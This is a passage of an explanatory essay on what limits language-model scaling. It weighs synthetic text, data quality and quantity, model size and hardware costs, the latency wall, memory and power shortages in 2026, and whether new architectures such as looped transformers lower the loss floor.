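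Their own experiment is more favourable to synthetic text. They had a 300-million-parameter model generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on that text together with the 200 million real tokens. The new model did much better than its teacher, reaching about the loss that strong weight decay alone would give with unlimited parameters. The synthetic text helped the new model learn more from the real tokens, as ensembling does, but it could not have added facts missing from them, because the teacher had learned only from those same tokens.

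Another method is to have a model rewrite existing documents. Qin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues in which a training mix with about 30% rephrased text reached the same quality five to ten times faster. In Qin and colleagues' own tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each document up to 16 times, for instance as a table or a list of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the rewrites worked clearly better than repeating the documents for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and clearly worse above about 190 million. They expect the method to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

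A stronger rewriter might do better, partly because it would add knowledge from its own training text. So these results, including the favourable ones, don't settle whether rewriting would bring large gains at the frontier.

Synthetic text has been most reliable in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, as in reinforcement learning. The check shows which of the model's attempts are right, which is information the corpus didn't contain.

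### Quantity and fit

A token count doesn't measure how well the text suits what a model should learn. Patel and Han tried to measure how much progress had come from better corpora and how much from better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public corpus and one open recipe, meaning the architecture, optimiser and other training choices. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which uses a trained filter to select text from the whole web. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2.

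They trained combinations of these from scratch, using up to 10^19 FLOP each. Since losses on different corpora aren't directly comparable, they compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0. Moving from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

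The combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. On that measure, the newer recipe added only about a quarter to the gain from the better corpus. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Many of the changes allowed stable training at sizes where older designs would have failed, and Patel and Han's runs were too small to show this benefit.

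GPT-4 took about two million times as much compute as their largest runs, and there are good reasons to expect the result to change with scale. The choice of text matters a great deal for a small model because it has little capacity, while a large model can absorb more of what the web contains. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared web text filtered to various degrees and found that, as compute grew, the unfiltered text went from the worst choice to the best. Strict filters leave less text, so a large run has to repeat what remains. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, reading all the unfiltered text once beat repeating a strictly filtered selection, though moderate filtering with some repetition was probably better than either.

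The 12-fold gain from the newer corpora also depends on the choice of test. OLMES contains questions in ordinary English prose, which may reward little of what a model learns from patents or code. That could explain why the Pile, a corpus that includes scientific papers, program code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han expect very different figures from tests of programming or problem-solving.

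Developers also cannot repeat such a gain indefinitely. Most of the corpora in the experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting more carefully does not create more text. The experiment did not cover synthetic text or newly collected human writing.

A slowdown in test scores late in training doesn't show whether a model is short of suitable text. *ZGCM-1* tracked one model's scores through pretraining and found that 92% of the total improvement on MMLU came before 2.5 trillion tokens, while the last 1.7 trillion added 2.6 percentage points. Any power law would predict smaller gains over that last stretch, since it less than doubled the amount of text, so the slowdown need not mean saturation.

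Whether the quantity of text or its fit is the tighter limit depends on the skill and on the amount of compute. A developer with little compute can't use all the text on the web and gains most by choosing text well. As compute grows, strict selection eventually leaves too little text, and quantity becomes the tighter limit. For general prediction of web text, that point could be close if frontier developers really do train at 100 times the usual ratio.

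Text suited to a particular skill can run out much sooner. Most web text is of little use for learning mathematics, so a stock of 300 trillion tokens is almost no guide to how much text can improve a model in that subject. Yet even specialised collections may hold more than ordinary training extracts. Kim and colleagues trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on 4 billion tokens from a mathematical corpus. Using smaller batches, repeated passes and an ensemble of eight models, they averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, slightly above the 39.2% that ordinary training reached with 73 billion tokens from the same corpus.

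Text from another field can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code could double the effective amount of training text, even when they tested the models only on natural language. A developer short of text on one subject may therefore be able to make up part of the shortfall with text on another, but only experiments can show which subjects help.

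## Whether model size and hardware are limits of their own

The transformer design sets no maximum number of parameters. In practice, larger models need more training text, and even a developer with enough text is limited by the cost of training the model, the memory it occupies and the cost of serving it to users.

### What a larger model costs

At the usual ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A model with ten times the parameters therefore needs ten times the text and 100 times the compute. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is within the range estimated for Claude Opus 4. A model with 15 trillion parameters needs 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP and 300 trillion tokens, about the whole usable stock of public text.

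Memory is a smaller obstacle in training than one might expect. If each parameter takes up 16 bytes, enough for its value and the extra numbers the optimiser stores for it, a model with 15 trillion parameters needs 240 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin chip carries up to 288 gigabytes (Sharma, 2026, *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring*), so about 830 of them could hold everything. But finishing the arithmetic in three months would take about 1.7 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips, even at their full 8-bit speed, and a cluster that large would have far more memory than the parameters need.

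Smaller models take less compute to serve, because each token a model processes for a user takes about two operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, estimates that 60% to 80% of developers' compute goes to inference. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with a quarter of Chinchilla's parameters would reach the same loss if it trained on 5.2 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take slightly less compute than training Chinchilla did, and each answer would take a quarter as much. But it would need 3.7 times as much text, so a developer who reduces serving compute this way uses up the supply of text sooner.

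Developers also have a reason not to make models too small. Epoch AI estimates that using ten times more training compute can cut the inference compute needed for the same level of ability to about a tenth. A laboratory that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could then get the same results with 10 units of each, or about a fifth of the total compute.

### Models that use part of their parameters

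Mixture-of-experts models weaken the link between size and computation, so they can store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides the parameters in many of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks one or a few of them for each token.

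*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) analyses a simplified mixture-of-experts model in which all the parameters belong to experts and each token goes to just one expert per layer. The table uses this design for a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored in one byte.

| | Dense model | 16 experts, one used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
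| Parameters used on each token | 1 trillion | 62.5 billion |
| Operations per token served | 2 trillion | 125 billion |
| Rubin chips needed to hold the model | 4 | 4 |
| Tokens processed together to keep an H100 busy | about 300 | about 4,800 |

The last row follows from the speed of the chip's memory. In the time an H100 takes to read one byte, it can do about 299 multiplications, each with an addition. If fewer than about 300 tokens use each parameter the chip reads, its processors sit idle. When 16 experts share the tokens equally, the server needs 16 times as many tokens at once to keep the processors busy. The design therefore suits a busy service better than a single user. It reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed.

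Mixture-of-experts models may not reduce the need for text. The Chinchilla formula describes dense models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the best amount of text for a mixture-of-experts model grows with its total parameters, though they list this as an open question. On that assumption, the compute that trains a dense model of 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens could instead train a 64-expert model of 8 trillion parameters, with only 125 billion active on each token, but that model would need 160 trillion tokens. The developer would escape one limit but move closer to the limit on text. Repeating text would be a poor remedy if such models overfit more than dense ones, as one experiment on repetition found.

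### Why more chips eventually stop helping

Extra chips speed up training only if they can work at the same time, and some of the work has to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an article about Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's paper, uses this fact to calculate the largest model anyone could train in a fixed time.

Each training step uses one batch of B tokens. The steps can't overlap, because each one starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 20N/B steps. If the run must finish within time T, each step can take at most TB/(20N).

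The work inside a step also has an order. The calculation goes forward through every layer and then backward through every layer, and each layer needs the result of the one before. With two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction, a model with n layers does 4n multiplications in sequence. If each of these takes at least a time t, however many chips share it, the whole step takes at least 4nt. This has to fit within the time available for the step:

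4nt ≤ TB/(20N), and therefore N ≤ TB/(80nt)

Epoch AI assumes a three-month training run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a minimum delay of 9 microseconds. The delay comes from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication on Nvidia's A100 chip and then added time for chips to exchange results. With these values, the model can't exceed roughly 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The run would take nearly 2 billion steps of about 4.3 milliseconds each, and adding chips wouldn't shorten the steps.

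Current training runs are far from this "latency wall". Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens in around two months. If its batches held 4 million tokens, each step took about 1.4 seconds, over 300 times the minimum step time for a 120-layer model.

Efficiency falls much earlier, because dividing the work among more chips leaves each chip with smaller matrices to multiply. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² memory reads and writes. Halving d cuts the arithmetic eightfold and the data movement fourfold, so below some size the processors spend their time waiting for data. The same happens with data sent between chips.

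In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of three-month runs on H100s, this starts to matter at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. They define that point as the size at which chips fall below 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. Beyond it, they estimate that doubling the number of chips would typically raise the total speed by 60% to 70%, though it would add nothing at the latency wall.

Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach 2 × 10^28 FLOP about three years after the article appeared in late 2024. By its figures, it would take closer to four years, since runs growing four- to fivefold a year from 5 × 10^25 FLOP would reach that size in the second half of 2028.

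Both thresholds depend on assumptions that engineers and researchers may be able to change:

| Assumption | Run size at which efficiency starts to fall (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 chips and the baseline training method | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips, instead of only within groups of eight | 4 × 10^29 |
| Fastest links and delays ten times shorter | 5 × 10^31 |
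| Batches that grow with the amount of text, as one 2024 study found | 3 × 10^30 |
| Batches that grow as fast as DeepSeek's researchers found | 3 × 10^33 |

Larger batches help because training on the same text then takes fewer steps. In the formula for the wall, doubling the batch doubles the largest possible model and so quadruples its training compute. But large batches eventually stop being useful. Each batch gives an estimate of how the parameters should change, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use the approximation that a step with batch size b achieves 1/(1 + c/b) of the best possible improvement, where c is the critical batch size. A batch of size c therefore achieves half of the best possible improvement. Doubling that batch raises the fraction to two-thirds, so each step takes twice the arithmetic but makes only a third more progress.

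The critical batch size grows as a model improves, but nobody outside the leading laboratories seems to know how fast. The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of 1,000 because they come from different measurements of this growth. The forecast of 2 × 10^28 therefore depends on how fast batches can grow, and it could be far too low if they can grow quickly.

Using fewer layers would also raise the limit, because halving the number of layers has the same effect in the formula as doubling the batch size. In the models Hoffmann and colleagues trained, the number of layers grew as N^0.27, which nearly cancels the growth in batch size as N^0.33 that Epoch AI assumed. But Hoffmann's team did not test whether wider, shallower models would do as well, so the effect of this change on performance is unknown.

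A developer who trains on more text per parameter than usual hits the wall at a lower level of compute, because a smaller model then takes more steps for the same compute. With the other values fixed, the size of the largest possible run is inversely proportional to the ratio of tokens to parameters. If frontier developers use 100 times the usual ratio, as Patel and Han wrote, the wall would be at 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI had thought feasible by 2030. More text may permit larger batches, which would make larger runs possible again.

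### How long construction takes

Developers may slow down well before they reach the latency wall, because large projects take longer to build. Epoch AI argued in its Gradient Updates newsletter in 2025 that investors won't pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They will fund a smaller increase and see what the resulting models earn before deciding on the next, so longer projects delay each decision.

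| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
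| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI probably had a stock of compute worth more than $15 billion in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

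The argument for a delay is more convincing than the projected date. An increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 67-fold, so adding one year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by less than two years, to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a longer delay by letting the extra time accumulate as compute grows. The article also gives the basic rate inconsistently, as a year near the beginning and eight months near the end.

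Builders can sometimes finish data centres much faster than usual. The company xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical, but Meta expected its Hyperion site, with more than 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of power, to take four to five years. Epoch AI also noted that a developer could keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its existing chips.

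The argument depends on investors waiting for results. By late 2026, some buyers were committing money years ahead. SK hynix, a memory maker, had contracts of up to five years with 14 major customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Such contracts let suppliers start building before the last round of investment has shown results. But investors were still asking about returns. SK hynix's finance chief acknowledged that large companies were examining the profitability and timing of their projects more closely, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026), a Romanian report based on Reuters.

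### Memory, chips, power and spending in late 2026

In late 2026, suppliers and analysts said memory was the input in short supply. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of ordinary memory (DRAM) placed beside the processor. Sharma reports that making one bit of HBM uses capacity that could have made about three bits of ordinary memory, so supplying AI chips also causes shortages elsewhere.

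SK hynix (2026) said in October that it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030, because advanced memory is difficult to produce and new factories take a long time to build. On its earnings call, the company said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. Mediafax reports that the company put demand for its HBM at twice what it could deliver.

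SK hynix had just earned an operating margin of 80% and benefits when customers fear a shortage, so its biggest customers' behaviour is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October. Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to multiyear agreements to buy memory. A company would be unlikely to make such commitments if it expected memory to become plentiful soon.

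Outside estimates point to a shortage but differ on how long it will last. Maruccia, in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, cites a Nikkei Asia report in which analysts expected supply to cover about 60% of HBM demand at the end of 2027. Memory makers would need to raise output by about 12% a year to close the gap, but the research firm Counterpoint expected 7.5%. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, thought the worst would last until mid-2027 and that supply was unlikely to match demand before late 2028. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, raises the possibility of later overcapacity.

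Money was also still going into packaging, which joins memory to processors and was the other bottleneck in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Nvidia had an agreement worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and was paying for expansion at other firms, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026).

These shortages had not stopped growth. Nvidia's data-centre revenue reached $107.6 billion in the quarter, 110% more than a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reports. In Epoch AI's data, the computing power a dollar buys grows by an average factor of 1.3 a year. At that rate, Nvidia's customers bought about 2.7 times as much computing power as a year earlier. Rising memory prices may have made the true figure lower.

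Even 2.7-fold growth is slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth of the largest training runs, so the runs can keep growing at that rate only by using a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of all installed AI computing power, which was growing 2.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after roughly five to seven years, so growth in training compute must eventually slow even without a new shortage.

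A lack of power could still stop a run that has enough chips. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that the largest runs would need about 10 GW by 2030, which only the largest power plants produce. Colossus, which Epoch AI believed to be the largest AI supercomputer at the time, used around 0.3 GW. Epoch AI considered power a serious difficulty, but one that developers could probably get round, for example with solar panels and batteries. The evidence from late 2026 shows that memory is scarce, but not that it is scarcer than power, because memory makers' order books don't show whether their customers would have run short of power next.

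### Delays, prices and physical limits

A memory shortage mostly delays training and makes it more expensive. Macquarie, an investment bank, estimated that memory made up about a third of spending on AI data centres and expected HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. If all data-centre memory doubled in price and nothing else changed, the same budget would buy 25% less equipment. At the usual growth in training compute, developers would reach any given size of training run about ten weeks late. If they never made up the lost compute, the Chinchilla formula implies that a model like Chinchilla would have a loss about 0.01 nats higher.

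Cost would probably limit training runs before latency did. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. A run at the latency wall would be 20 times as large. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, and Epoch AI cites a theoretical analysis in which AI hardware can still improve at least 50-fold.

The latency wall is closer to a hard limit, because more money can't overcome it with the same equipment and training method. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think delays could perhaps become ten times shorter without a major change in technology, which would raise the wall 100-fold. Part of the delay is physical, since light takes about 3.3 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Two data centres that far apart couldn't complete even one exchange of signals within the 4.3-millisecond steps of a run at the wall, so a run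 that large couldn't be spread over distant sites to find enough power. The wall's position also depends on the training method. If batches can grow much faster than the number of layers, the wall could rise as high as 3 × 10^36 FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the whole world consumes in a year.

None of these limits is a floor in the loss. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would end about 0.05 nats above the floor and a run at the latency wall about 0.02 nats, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. These are extreme extrapolations, but they illustrate the difference. A developer stopped by chips, power or latency could still improve its model with a larger run, which better hardware or a better training method would make possible. At the floor, the same improvements would only make it cheaper to reach the same loss.

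## Whether a new architecture raises the limit

The constants in the Chinchilla formula, including the floor, come from experiments with one architecture, the transformer. A different architecture could have different constants and might lower the floor, which better chips and larger training runs can't do.

### Floor, exponent and shift

For a well-planned training run, loss falls with compute roughly as floor + k/C^α, where C is compute and k and α are constants. A new architecture can change the floor, k or α. Lowering the floor raises the limit, because the new design can reach losses that the old one could not reach with any amount of compute. If the architecture only reduces k, developers can reach the same loss with a fixed fraction of the compute. If it only increases α, the saving grows as compute increases, but the loss still can't fall below the old floor.

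The table compares an invented old design with three invented replacements. Compute is in multiples of today's largest run.

| Design | Formula | Loss at C = 1 | Loss at C = 100 | Loss at C = 10,000 | Loss with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.80 + 0.40/C^0.15 | 2.200 | 2.000 | 1.900 | 1.80 |
| Shifted | 1.80 + 0.35/C^0.15 | 2.150 | 1.975 | 1.888 | 1.80 |
| Steeper | 1.80 + 0.35/C^0.20 | 2.150 | 1.939 | 1.855 | 1.80 |
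| Lower floor | 1.75 + 0.40/C^0.15 | 2.150 | 1.950 | 1.850 | 1.75 |

All three replacements look equally good at today's scale. The shifted design always needs 2.4 times less compute than the old one. The steeper design needs 11 times less at C = 100 and 52 times less at C = 10,000. Only the third design gets below 1.80, and that takes about a million times today's compute.

Up to C = 10,000, the steeper curve and the curve with the lower floor never differ by more than about 0.013 nats, so it takes very accurate measurements to tell them apart. Researchers often make this harder by estimating the floor for one design and subtracting it from the losses of every other. If they subtracted 1.80 from the losses in the last row, they would find an exponent of about 0.18 between C = 1 and C = 100 instead of the true 0.15, and they would report a steeper curve when the design had lowered the floor.

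### What a fixed number of layers can compute

There are theoretical reasons to think the transformer has limits of its own. One is that it does a fixed number of rounds of computation per token, however hard the token is to predict. Each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, which makes training fast but means that work that has to happen in order can only be done from one layer to the next.

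William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems that constant-depth threshold circuits can solve. These circuits are networks of simple gates that count their inputs. Their number of layers stays fixed as the input gets longer, though the number of gates may grow. Suppose a text describes a series of shuffles of five cups and asks where each cup ended up. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that no such circuits can answer this for series of every length.

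The theorem applies when inputs grow without limit while the depth stays fixed. For an input of any given length, a network with enough layers can solve the problem. It can combine the shuffles in pairs, halving their number each round, so a series of 1,024 shuffles takes only ten rounds. Some other problems seem to have no such shortcut, because each step needs the result of the one before. But the floor in a scaling law is the limit for infinitely large models, and developers normally add layers as they make models larger. The theorem therefore doesn't show that transformers as a family have a higher floor than other designs.

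A transformer can solve more kinds of problems if it writes out its reasoning, even with the same architecture. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that suitable transformers can follow a series of shuffles of any length if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of that length, such as its square or cube, they can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs show that suitable parameters exist but do not show that training will find them.

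In ordinary pretraining, however, the model has to predict each token in one pass. If the next token is the result of a long calculation that the text leaves out, as with the prime factors in Yudkowsky's example, a shallow model will predict it badly even if it could have worked out the answer in writing. A deeper design could lower the loss on such tokens, but they may be too rare in ordinary text to change the average loss much.

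### The output layer

The other theoretical limit is at the end of the network. For each position in a text, the model condenses what it has computed into a list of d numbers. The output layer compares this list with a stored list for each token in the vocabulary, and a step called softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

For example, suppose a model has a d of 1 and stores the numbers 1, 2 and 3 for three tokens. It scores each token by multiplying the stored number by the number it has computed. If the computed number is positive, the third token gets the highest score, and if it is negative, the first one does. The model can't make the second token the most probable in any context. With two numbers per token, it could place the tokens around a circle, and each could then be the most probable in some context.

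Real models represent each context with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can usually rank the right token first, but they can't produce every possible set of probabilities. A model's log-probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. If the model uses d numbers per context, the table can have at most d + 1 independent rows, while the table for real language could have as many as there are tokens. A small model might have a d of 768 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

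Zhilin Yang and colleagues described this "softmax bottleneck" in 2018. They proposed mixing several output distributions, which removes the restriction, and obtained better predictions on the small test corpora of the time. Nathan Godey and colleagues later linked the bottleneck to a drop in performance that some small models show late in training (*Why do small language models underperform?*, 2024). They found the problem in models that represent each token with fewer than about 1,000 numbers.

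The largest models are several thousand numbers wide, so this evidence suggests that the problem shrinks as models grow. The restriction also doesn't necessarily cause much loss, because a table with a few thousand independent rows might approximate the true one closely. In the Chinchilla formula, the output layer contributes to the penalty for limited size. It would contribute to the floor only if developers kept the width fixed while enlarging everything else.

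### Designs that steepen the curve

If two architectures differed only by a constant factor in the compute they need, their loss curves could never cross. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten designs, including ordinary transformers, convolutional networks and Universal Transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. It found that the best design could change with scale. So at least some of the differences were more than a constant factor in compute, although curves can also cross when the training settings suit one model size better than another.

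The most important architecture change in language models was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both architectures at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss 3.4 nats above the assumed floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 nats above it. The transformer's advantage therefore grew as the loss fell, whereas a design that only shifted the curve would have had the same advantage at both losses.

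They also built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements, in the activation function, normalisation, encoding of word positions and learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was nearly identical to the modern version's. By this measure, the post-2017 architectural refinements they tested reduced the compute needed to train transformers without making the curve steeper. The gains also overlapped, since multiplying the effects of the individual changes, including the move from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

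Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for notable models in 2023, and credit the switch to transformers with a 352-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, this is 72% of all the gains they could account for. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed published results for 230 models, had put the transformer's contribution at about sevenfold, or 20% of the total gain over nine years. But it compared the designs at the same model size and amount of text, and acknowledged that this could understate the benefit if transformers also make it easier to use more compute.

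The 352-fold figure is uncertain too, because it extrapolates over several orders of magnitude of compute from an experiment whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning how to train large transformers than large LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve the LSTM's curve.

More recent experiments suggest that the transformer's own exponent can still improve. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divided transformers into an opening group of layers, a middle group and a closing group, and tried several changes. One was a "boundary operator" between the groups:

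new state = normalised state + α × output of the opening group

Here α is a fixed weight, not the exponent. In a standard transformer, each layer adds its result to a running total. As the total grows, each later layer changes it proportionally less, until deep layers have almost no effect. Normalising the total restores their influence, and adding back the opening group's output reintroduces information about the input.

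Another change was to make the model deeper partway through training. According to the team, a network learns simple patterns first and needs its full depth only later, so a model that is deep from the start wastes compute. The version that worked best used two middle groups at first and four towards the end, each with its own parameters.

| Change to the standard transformer | Compute advantage at 10^18 FLOP | Compute advantage at 10^20 FLOP | Effect on the curve |
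|---|---|---|---|
| More layers for the same width | 1.08 times | 1.08 times | Shift |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 times | 1.25 times | Steeper |
| Boundary operator and two middle groups | 1.19 times | 1.34 times | Steeper |
| The same, growing to four middle groups | 1.30 times | 1.55 times | Steeper |

Sharing one set of parameters across the middle groups increased the compute the model needed by a roughly constant 6% to 16%. Reusing layers therefore saved memory but didn't steepen the curve by itself.

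Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately. When they instead trained the version with the boundary operator using the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in the exponent vanished. Earlier studies that used the same settings for every design could have missed such improvements. A false improvement could also appear if the settings for the standard design suited small models better than large ones, although the team's checks found little sign of this.

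They then trained a model with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than forecast. The error favours the new design, but it isn't small. The Delphi forecast extrapolated much further, with a far smaller error.

The new design's advantage over the standard transformer was 1.8 times at that scale, and the fitted curves project 2.7 times at 10^25 FLOP. A 2.7-fold saving in compute equals seven to nine months of growth in the largest training runs at the current rate. That would be useful to a developer, but it is far less than the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

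The same team found a larger benefit when text was scarce. They trained models for ten passes over 100 million tokens. The best number of times to reuse the middle layers rose with compute, from about once at the smallest budget to about seven times at the largest. Reusing layers matched the best loss they got by enlarging the model, and used 2.2 times less compute. This is probably because overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores, and reusing layers adds none. Architecture can therefore partly relieve the data bottleneck.

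### Designs that share an exponent

Other studies, several of which Wang reviews, have found that changing the design leaves the exponent unchanged. In machine translation, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that the exponents for data stayed mostly stable when they changed the architecture, filtered the text or added random noise. Volkova and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers and found that fitting a separate exponent for each gave unstable results. They forecast larger runs better by assuming the same exponents for every optimiser and letting only the efficiency vary. Liu and Gore (2026) propose that the exponents for training time, width and depth are the same across a broad class of models.

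Barkeshli and colleagues provide indirect support for this view. They used transformers with only two layers and a context of 100 tokens to reproduce several of the main findings about language-model scaling, so the broad pattern evidently doesn't depend on the details of a large modern network.

These results agree with Gundlach and colleagues' finding about the retro transformer, and with Millidge's view that the data determine the exponent while the architecture determines the constants. They are harder to reconcile with the LSTM comparison. Perhaps most redesigns change how efficiently a model learns, while a few change which patterns it can learn early. The 2020 scaling-law paper had already found that transformers pulled ahead of LSTMs by making better use of long contexts.

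Wang's mathematical model shows that the order in which a system learns patterns can by itself change the scaling exponent. Suppose two systems can represent the same patterns, whose importance declines as a power law. In both, the unbroken run of learned patterns, starting from the most important, grows at the same slow rate, but one system also learns many useful patterns further down the list. In Wang's example, the exponent ranges from 0.15 to 0.40, depending on how much the system learns beyond the first pattern it misses. Both systems eventually reach the same lowest loss because they can represent the same patterns, so even firm proof of a steeper exponent would not show that an architecture had raised the limit.

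### Whether any design has lowered the floor

Neither of the two main studies of exponents could have detected a lower floor. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 nats from the losses of both LSTMs and transformers, and Chen and colleagues estimated the floor for the standard transformer and used it for every variant. If an architecture they tested had a lower floor, they would have recorded it as a steeper exponent.

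*SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, provides a more direct test. It compared mixture-of-experts transformers with versions that run the middle half of their layers twice, and fitted a separate floor for each. Running layers twice takes extra compute, so the researchers made the looped models narrower and gave them more experts to replace the lost parameters. In one pair, they cut the width from 1,280 to 1,056 and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. This kept compute per token within 3% of the standard model's and total parameters within 0.4%.

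The looped design had a steeper curve than the ordinary design, with a compute exponent of 0.250 against 0.237. It saved 7% to 10% of the training compute at 10^20 FLOP and 15% to 18% at 10^21. Its fitted floor was 0.005 nats higher, but the researchers attribute this gap to noise because it is smaller than the typical error of either fit.

But if this small gap were real, the published exponents and savings would imply that the two curves meet again at roughly 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's training compute, and that the looped design is worse beyond that point. *SMELT* warns that predictions for 10^25 FLOP would need support from training runs of that size. At 10^22 FLOP, about five times its largest run, the 95% intervals for two of its three saving estimates already reach zero.

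Wang points out that the experiment also can't isolate the effect of looping, because the two designs differ in width, number of experts and attention settings as well. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reusing layers did not steepen the curve.

### A reported ceiling on a task

Some researchers look for architectural ceilings in test scores instead of loss. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two families of open transformers, OPT and Pythia. On 250 mathematics questions from MMLU, the OPT models scored between 19% and 20% at every size from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, although their loss on the questions fell by 31%. Accuracy in arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31% over the same range. Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 or 2 billion parameters brings little benefit on knowledge-intensive tasks.

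Marín tested models that were already old in January 2024, and leaves open whether the limit comes from the architecture or from how developers trained these two families. Chinchilla is also a transformer that predicts the next token, and its average across all of MMLU was far higher. That makes a general ceiling for the architecture unlikely, though the average includes easier subjects than mathematics.

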